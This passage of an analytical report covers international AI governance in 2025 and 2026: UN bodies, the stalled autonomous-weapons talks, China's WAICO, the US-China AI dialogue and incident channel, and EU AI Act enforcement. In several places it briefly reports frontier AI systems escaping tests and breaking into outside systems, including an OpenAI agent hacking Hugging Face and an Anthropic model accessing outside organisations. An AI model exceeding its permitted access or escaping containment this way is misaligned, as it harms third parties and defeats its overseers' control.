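### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence each year without recommending policies. Military AI is outside its remit. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting open to every government. The first was in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027.

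Neither body can bind anyone. The Assembly asked the Dialogue's chairs to summarise the discussion but did not ask governments to negotiate a text, so the July meeting could not commit them to anything new.

The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Because the Assembly decides by majority, American opposition could not stop the panel, but it makes Washington less likely to act on the panel's findings.

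Before the first Dialogue, Knight, who heads an American foundation, argued in *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus* that people should judge it by whether it created lasting infrastructure, not by its final declaration. Knight wanted networks through which governments could share their failures, trusted channels for news of safety incidents, and independent capacity to test models.

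Later in July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN network that helps countries build AI capacity, and that the UN would soon propose a development fund, according to Caixin Global. The network and the proposed fund may help poorer countries use AI, but they do not help the United States and China warn or restrain each other.

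### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Governments discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members, including the United States, Russia and China. Members can add protocols that restrict particular weapons. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal, and they last agreed on a new protocol in 2003.

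UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* shows how slowly the talks on autonomous weapons have moved. CCW members decided in 2013 to hold informal meetings and in 2016 to set up a group of government experts, which met for 62 days between 2017 and 2023. The experts agreed on 11 guiding principles by 2019 but adopted no substantive report in 2021. In 2023 they agreed that nobody should use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. This added little because the laws of war already apply to every weapon.

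Later in 2023, members asked the experts to draft elements of an agreement but left open whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair wrote a text and revised it over several sessions. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 46 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text at the end of 2025, and 76 were by September 2026. Those 76 included 70 members of the convention, a majority of the convention's members.

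In October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations on AI weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). China did not vote against. It has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover few real weapons.

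#### The November 2026 review conference

CCW members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what should follow. Peru's ambassador had proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years, ending in a draft protocol. A group of seven countries wanted 25 days and a draft within one year. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, tracks how the wording of the proposal's central sentence changed over the week. Løvold supports a treaty and blames both powers, but the changes are informative whichever side the reader takes.

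| When | What members would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Perhaps only "consider and formulate" an "instrument" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly set out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", its legal status left open |
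| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and members will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that existing law already covered autonomous weapons.

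Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, called the result a significant step forward (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Its foreign ministry also saw the result as proof that progress was possible despite geopolitical tension (Ticinonews, *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»*, 2026).

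The International Committee of the Red Cross disagreed and regretted that members had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for a binding treaty (ICRC, 2026). Its president and Guterres had asked in 2023 for a ban by 2026. They repeated the appeal in August 2026, and The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that governments had not acted on the first one.

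The successive mandates slightly support the Swiss view. Members asked for "possible measures" in 2021, for "elements of an instrument" in 2023, and for an instrument in 2026. But this change in wording took five years, and the United States or Russia can still veto whatever the experts write.

#### What the weapons talks imply for AI agreements

These talks are the best evidence in the record for the argument from institutional failure. After 13 years, supporters of a treaty had a draft and a large majority, but a few military powers still blocked it.

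However, the United States and Russia took the same side despite their rivalry, because both wanted to remain free to develop these weapons. The dispute that blocked progress was not between the United States and China. Governments guard military tools more closely than almost anything else, so this failure is weak evidence about whether rivals can cooperate on a task such as warning each other of accidents.

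The consensus rule also made it easy for any one government to block an agreement. Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. They would probably succeed sooner, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents it as a response to developing countries that want to close the gap in access to AI. Twenty-nine states, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed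 on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

A European office that follows Chinese standards policy describes the new body in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. A Council will take decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. WAICO has three priorities:

- helping developing countries to gain skills in AI and access to it, through training and joint research
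- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encouraging open-source development
- supporting the UN's own work on AI

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's tasks. WAICO says it wants to reduce risks and promote safe AI, but none of its listed tasks would require China to train, test or release a model differently.

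WAICO is independent of the UN, although its agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter and Guterres attended the signing. It is unclear whether the agreement has entered into force, because the Chinese foreign ministry announced signatures, and treaties of this kind normally take effect only after enough signatories ratify them. WAICO was still settling its leadership after the eight later signatures.

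#### Members and absentees

SESEC lists 16 WAICO members in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Taiwan and every member of the European Union are absent, so WAICO includes none of the main non-Chinese suppliers of advanced chips and chipmaking machinery.

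SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. About two-fifths of those people live in China, and most of the other members have limited technical capacity in AI.

#### A global institution or one side's group?

The case for calling WAICO global is that any state may join. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, contrast this with Western-led bodies that expect members to share democratic values. In June 2026, before the signing, they scored each of their 15 cases by adding up its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the UN's new bodies 0 and the EU's AI Act −2. They concluded that no existing global body both put development first and was open to any state, whatever its values.

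That may be right, but WAICO was scored from China's own description of its plans. It also received the highest possible mark for breadth because it is open to all, while the Bletchley Park summit received only 0.6, even though both the United States and China signed its declaration. For rules on frontier AI, a forum's actual participants matter more than its openness to others.

Other evidence suggests that WAICO is built around one power. China proposed it, hosts it and is its only member near the AI frontier. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of loans and construction abroad, and asks whether members will end up adopting Chinese standards. Guey and colleagues themselves see WAICO as a case of "competitive regime creation", in which states that dislike the existing rules build a new institution to contest them.

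Kenya also belongs to the network of testing institutes, and Brazil and Indonesia deal with both sides, so WAICO's members are not simply an anti-American bloc. Many probably joined for practical help. Cambodia's prime minister, for example, told the Shanghai conference that developing countries needed better access to advanced models and computing power. China has kept signing summit declarations, so WAICO has not replaced the wider forums.

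For now, WAICO is best described as a Chinese-led group that other countries can join. Its funding and its Council's votes will be better evidence of whether it is a global institution than its stated aims are. The case for calling it one would be much stronger if other members held the senior posts, or if it adopted a standard that Chinese companies had opposed.

WAICO's work on standards could make an agreement between the United States and China easier or harder to reach. If WAICO adopted the same tests as other bodies, negotiators would have less to settle. If it developed its own, companies would have one more place to look for a lenient standard, a problem Roberts and colleagues already saw among the existing bodies.

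### Is three years long enough to call it failure?

Three years is short compared with how long treaties usually take. The first limits on nuclear testing came 18 years after Hiroshima, and the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after chemists first warned about the ozone layer. The nuclear accident conventions came much faster, but only after the Chernobyl disaster prompted them.

Governments may have less time to agree on AI because, as Barnett warns, better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a dangerous model needs. A limit that governments could have checked in 2023 may be much harder to check now. Judging by the weapons talks, more time would not help if powerful members did not want the result.

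The efforts that have lasted are the expert report, the joint tests, the companies' safety policies and the UN panel, all of which involve knowledge. Most survived a change of government in Washington or outright US opposition, so they are sturdier than the summit declarations. They are also shallow, since no worldwide forum has yet produced a limit on frontier AI that the United States or China would not have kept anyway.

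This record is what we would expect if the argument from institutional failure is right, and it is strong evidence against a worldwide limit on AI in the near future. It is much weaker evidence against the argument from shared incentives, which concerns particular tasks that both rivals need done. For example, none of these forums has seriously tried to get the United States and China to run an incident channel. Presidents Trump and Xi have also discussed AI directly with each other.

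## Direct talks between the United States and China

Direct talks are a stricter test of both arguments than any worldwide forum, because no third country can veto the result and the negotiators don't have to satisfy 190 governments. The United Nations therefore can't be blamed if Washington and Beijing still fail to agree on anything that changes their behaviour.

### Two small steps in 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office.

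That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already said this with Britain and France in 2022, and there is no public evidence that China planned to let a machine decide. The statement therefore required very little change from either country. Sun nevertheless considers it meaningful in *Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities*, and suggests that the two countries promote the principle to the other nuclear powers. Such a promise could still be useful if it led a third country to change its plans.

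### Beijing in May, Washington in September

President Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. A few days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the two had agreed that their governments would hold talks about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Beijing also had a more immediate aim, which CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) describes as heading off new American tariffs and export controls.

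The two governments described that summit differently. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that Washington advertised deals and Beijing a doctrine, and that the two meant different things by "stability". Liu calls this a "mutually useful ambiguity".

U.S. and Chinese officials first discussed AI in detail the weekend before Xi's September state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Associated Press, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue between the two countries and as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

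The presidents then agreed on a continuing dialogue and an incident channel. Each government announced the deal in its own statement. The American wording below comes from Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

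| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warnings | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

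"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese announcement kept the ordinary term. The difference may be only stylistic, but it could cause trouble if one side later argued that an accident with a modest system was not an "SI incident".

The two descriptions of the dialogue's purpose are otherwise almost identical, so officials probably negotiated them closely. But the two sides promised only to exchange views, which is the least demanding form of governance. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wanted to limit the dialogue to that. Stan quotes him warning that it must not "drift toward global governance".

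The countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). It is therefore unclear which channel they would use if a military AI system caused an accident.

The order of events bears on whether rivals need a shock before they make commitments. The presidents agreed to hold talks in May. The incident channel followed a summer in which frontier models repeatedly breached outside computer systems, as Al-Sayed (2026) recounts in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*. The agreement to hold talks therefore did not depend on those breaches, though the creation of the incident channel may have.

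### What an alert would require

Al-Sayed, a scientist at the US advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, compares the channel with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. These centers operate around the clock and send each other notifications in a fixed format, mostly about arms control agreements. The format makes clear what to report and helps the recipient understand it.

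The AI channel had no such public rules two months after the summit. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements left three things open:

- *Staffing.* Neither government had said which office would send and receive alerts. The US Treasury led the talks, but cyber agencies and AI testers would probably know more about an incident.
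- *Threshold.* Neither had defined a "serious incident". It might mean any model that escapes a test, or only one that damages something in the other country.
- *Duties.* Neither had said whether the recipient must reply or investigate, or whether the sender must shut down the model.

Governments may also learn of an incident too late. The nuclear centres report what governments do with their own weapons, but private companies run the frontier AI models. Al-Sayed points out that US regulation is light and that some recent intrusions became public only because companies reported themselves. For example, EconoTimes reports that during an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for medical statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

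If a similar model entered the network of a Chinese power company, its developer would have to notice, decide to tell the US government, and explain the event well enough for officials to warn the Chinese government. Chinese engineers might find the model before the warning arrived. An incident channel between the governments would therefore work much better if each required its own companies to report such events quickly.

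Washington might also prefer to stay silent. As an invented example, suppose Beijing has a 50% chance of finding the intrusion on its own and, if it does, a 10% chance of mistaking the accident for an attack, which would do the United States 100 units of harm. The expected harm from silence is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5 units. If a warning would prevent the mistake but do 3 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, Washington should send it. If Beijing has only a 20% chance of finding the intrusion, the expected harm from silence falls to 2 units and Washington does better to say nothing. The two options are equally harmful when that chance is 30%.

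Self-interest gives each country reason to warn the other mainly about incidents that the other would probably discover anyway. These warnings are useful because they could stop an accident from turning into a conflict. A self-interested country is less likely to warn about a hidden fault, unless the fault could also spread back to it.

The recipient also has to believe the warning. A government could attack on purpose and then use the channel to call it an accident. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues that the two countries haven't agreed on when to notify each other or how to respond. Technical details would help establish what happened, but they might reveal how the model works or which defences failed.

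Even a well-designed channel fails if one side doesn't answer. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military contacts and suspended climate talks. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. China has thus treated communication partly as a favour it can withdraw, which would defeat the purpose of a channel for handling incidents.

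### Bessent's agenda for November

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in control, but he warned against "illusions" about their differences.

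An exchange of testing methods would go further than the September texts. It could help each country find dangerous abilities in its own models, and it requires no inspectors. But a rival can learn from a detailed hacking test which skills the tester considers important, and a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass.

It is less clear that China agreed to this agenda. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary omitted testing models before release. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's report on Bessent's speech, mentioned shared risks and misunderstandings but left out both testing and alerts. It also replaced "super intelligence" with "artificial intelligence". The omission of alerts proves little, since the same agency had announced the incident channel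 in September, but testing appears only in the American account.

It is also unclear whether the promised November round took place. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but by 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, but by early December neither government appeared to have announced a working session of the dialogue. The leaders' meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and drugs, so it could hardly have included a serious exchange of testing methods.

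### Human involvement in military decisions

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and always keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump, appelant aux efforts continus* (2026). His reported remark was about AI in general and did not mention the military.

Bessent announced a more specific agreement on American television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in three ways. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

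The version covering any military decision would forbid a drone from choosing its own target, but the version covering only the launch of major operations would allow it if a person had ordered the operation. "Involved" is also a weak standard, since an officer who approves 500 targets in ten minutes on a computer's advice would meet it.

The agreement is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but vaguer. It probably requires little change from the United States, because Pentagon policy has called for human judgement over the use of force since 2012. In the same week, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons, so Washington was evidently willing to state a principle with Beijing but not to make it law.

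### What the rivals did in the same weeks

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the best that China could buy with a licence. He also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

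China had proposed restrictions of its own a month earlier. Its draft of 16 October listed 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to another AsiaOne report, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The draft exempted technology that was already public and offered simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

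In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump also told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). This is consistent with his deal with Xi, since an incident channel is not regulation, but it suggests that he had little wish to expand the deal.

### Export controls as leverage and as a source of distrust

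Export controls usually require companies to get a licence before selling goods or technologies on a government's list abroad. Because the government can grant, refuse or withdraw these licences, it can use them in bargaining.

The trade deal of autumn 2025 shows how direct talks can work, with each country easing restrictions in return for relief from the other's. China promised to remove existing and planned controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The United States delayed a rule against affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies until 10 November 2026, as Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reported.

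But each country also doubts that the other is keeping its word. In early November 2026, the US trade representative urged China to fully carry out its past commitments, including those on rare earths, while China complained about American restrictions (Sedensky 2026, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*).

The same kind of exchange could in principle support an AI agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States gives China access to better chips, a gain of 10 for China and a loss of 6 for the United States. In return, China limits the release of dangerous model weights, a gain of 8 for the United States and a loss of 5 for China. Overall, the United States gains 2 and China gains 5. But if China sees a 50% chance that the United States will withdraw the chips after China has complied, it values the access at only 5 and expects no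 net gain from the deal.

The leverage also weakens as China finds substitutes for American chips. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, though he thought it was many years behind. Chinese commentators expect further restrictions to speed up that effort, according to Asia Times (2026). If domestic chips reduced the value of American ones to China from 10 to 4, the exchange above would fail even if the two sides trusted each other completely.

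Washington has to be willing to lift chip restrictions if it wants to bargain with them, but it has to keep them to preserve its lead. Beijing has little reason to make concessions if it believes the restrictions will stay whatever it does.

Export controls could still help carry out an agreement. A Chinese licensing office that can stop a company from deploying a model abroad could also enforce a promise to keep dangerous models from terrorists. American restrictions on chips give Washington some influence over who trains large models. Either government could use these powers for safety or to gain an advantage over its rival, and each will tend to suspect the other of seeking an advantage.

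### A narrow deal or an empty promise?

The September deal looks much like the cooperation that functionalists recommend. It concerns a limited task, benefits both countries about equally and requires no shared values. Sun describes such cooperation as "functional rather than ideological". The deal also suits an American government that rejects global governance, so outside pressure is unlikely to explain it.

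The talks have also continued despite some friction. The new chip restrictions did not stop the Shenzhen meeting, and the presidents added a principle on military AI three days later. This was only a mild test of the talks, because relations were unusually warm. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power.

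A sceptical reading is that the leaders wanted something friendly to announce and chose promises that required them to give up nothing. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded after the May summit that strategic competition was unchanged. Nothing published since then shows that either country has delayed a model, changed a weapon or revealed a secret because of the talks.

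The sceptical reading fits the results better so far. The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but have not shown that they can do either reliably. However, an incident channel was never meant to slow down AI, so it would be unfair to call it a failure for not limiting frontier models. Two months is also a short time to set one up.

A first real alert would be the most informative event, especially if the sender gave the warning before the incident became public and included enough detail for the recipient to act. If a serious incident leaked and no warning had been sent, that would support the sceptics. Outsiders may never hear of a successful alert, so their best early evidence would be a named office on each side, regular test messages, and domestic rules that require companies to report incidents.

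Exchanging test methods would also be informative, depending on what the countries exchanged. Neither would give up anything by handing over published papers. If American and Chinese testers ran the same unpublished test on their own models and compared results, each would give the other something useful. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

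The next test of the AI dialogue may be a trade dispute, because the dialogue grew out of trade talks and could suffer if they collapse. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce lapsed and both governments still kept the dialogue staffed, that would be good evidence that they value it for their own protection.

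## The record of regional and like-minded agreements

Global forums have not limited frontier AI, and the United States and China have promised each other little beyond talks and warnings. Smaller groups might do better because fewer governments have to agree. Louisa Tomar, who works for a US organisation that promotes private enterprise abroad, argued in Diplomatic Courier in April 2026 that regional bodies such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) already seem better than global talks at building trust and lowering compliance costs.

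Tomar offers no data for this and focuses mostly on rules that help companies do business across a region. Restraining frontier developers is harder. A small group would have to agree on stricter rules than the whole world would accept and then get American and Chinese companies to follow them, which the European Union has come closest to doing.

### What the EU requires of frontier developers

The EU's AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024. It is a law, not a treaty, so it applies directly in all 27 member states and courts can enforce it. No single government could have vetoed it, because EU governments vote on such laws by qualified majority.

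Part of the Act covers general-purpose models. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, these are models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train. Their developers must document how they work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also:

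- test the model, including by simulated attack
- assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm
- report serious incidents to the authorities
- protect the model against theft and tampering

*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among large-scale harms. The EU has therefore made compulsory much of what companies promised voluntarily in Seoul in 2024.

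The Act does not limit how capable a model may be or require permission to train one. The leading American developers already tested their models and published safety policies, so the main new requirements for them are to report incidents and answer an outside authority's questions. The Act also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Market access as leverage

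The EU AI Act covers foreign companies if they offer AI in the EU or if organisations there use their AI's output. A company that breaks the rules for general-purpose models risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion.

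Companies often follow European rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than two, a pattern that Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the "Brussels effect". It works well for safety tests because a developer trains a frontier model once, so the results of tests run to comply with EU rules also apply to the model it sells elsewhere. It works less well for restrictions on release, because a company can skip Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld some models that handle images as well as text from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and released them elsewhere.

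Suppose, with invented numbers, that European sales are worth 20 to a developer and complying with European rules costs 5. The developer would comply. If a stricter rule delayed its next model and cost it 30 worldwide because competitors got ahead, it would leave Europe. But if countries whose sales were worth another 15 adopted the same rule, leaving all these markets would cost 35 and the developer would stay. Europe alone can probably secure testing and reporting, but a strict limit on frontier AI would need a larger group of markets.

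The EU has less leverage over Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. A company with few European sales has little to lose, and removing a model from the market does not delete the copies people have already downloaded. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply. Euronews (2025) reported that companies that did not sign could expect more scrutiny. The first list of signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but no Chinese developer.

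### What the Commission has enforced

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

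The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions.

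The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned break-ins during the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, so it asked for more. This is modest evidence of depth, since the Office used the law to demand more than the companies had chosen to disclose.

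In September a spokesman for the Commission said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). None of these reports describes the Commission doing so or fining a developer. The procedural rules for fines were still in draft in October (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

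Enforcement also faces a legal problem. Bot Mutiny reports that experts dispute whether the Act covers the summer's break-ins. One likely reason is that the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, and the break-ins happened during testing. If the Act doesn't cover the break-ins, it is weakest in the months when a developer has a new model that nobody outside the company can examine.

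The AI Office is also small. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), supported by a panel of 60 independent experts. The Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, one of the few ways to learn about work that a company hides.

Incident reporting has had a mixed start. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, so the dispute may be about how quickly. Still, EU law imposes a duty to report incidents, which the incident channel between Washington and Beijing does not.

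### What the July 2026 amendment postponed

An amendment known as the AI Omnibus delayed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the European Commission gives a new date of 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendment also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content depicting people without their consent.

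It is hard to tell how much of the delay US pressure caused, though critics see the delay as proof that outside pressure can weaken even the strongest regional law. Vice President Vance attacked European AI rules at the Paris summit in February 2025, and that August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. But dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, and the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late.

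The amendment also left the duties of frontier developers in place, and the Commission's power to enforce them took effect on schedule. If American pressure was meant to protect the leading American labs from the Act, it has not yet changed the rules that affect them most.

Pressure could still affect enforcement. In December 2025 the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under a different digital law. Later that month, the United States responded by barring entry to Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed that law. Fining a leading AI developer would be a harder test of the Commission's willingness to enforce its rules, because the US government treats frontier AI as a source of national power.

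### The Council of Europe convention

In May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty devoted to AI. The United States, Canada and Japan helped to negotiate it, but China did not take part. Signatories promise to ensure that AI is compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

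The United States, Britain and the EU signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. Canada and Japan followed in early 2025. It takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. A year after it opened, no signatory had ratified it.

The exemptions matter more for frontier AI than the delay. Governments do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and national defence is outside it altogether. The convention also exempts most research and development before a system becomes available. Each government may apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other means. The United States could therefore ratify the convention and still leave the Pentagon's systems and most work on OpenAI's unreleased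 models outside it.

The choice about private companies was a compromise with the United States and some of its allies, which had wanted the convention to cover only public bodies. Like the United Nations, a regional organisation had weakened its text to keep a great power involved. The negotiators, however, were trying to protect human rights from AI already in use, not to restrain a race between rivals.

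### ASEAN's guide and the African Union's strategy

ASEAN published its voluntary *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024. It advises companies to tell people when AI helps make a decision about them, and to prevent algorithms from worsening discrimination. EU officials had encouraged Asian governments to adopt rules like Europe's, but ASEAN preferred advice that each member could adapt.

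This caution suits ASEAN's position between the United States and China, because making few demands of either power allows it to host both. In a single month of 2024, ASEAN agreed with the United States to work on compatible approaches to AI governance and "noted" a Chinese governance initiative without endorsing it. Several members have since joined the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization.

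The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, adopted in July 2024, is a non-binding development plan for the Union's 55 members. It calls for African data, skills and computing infrastructure, and for African governments to help write global rules instead of receiving them from others.

Making such a text binding could take many years. The African Union adopted a treaty on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014, but it took effect only in 2023, when a fifteenth country ratified it.

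### The G7 and the OECD

Like-minded groups have been faster. The G7 began its Hiroshima Process on advanced AI in May 2023 and agreed on a code of conduct for developers by the end of October, whereas the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law.

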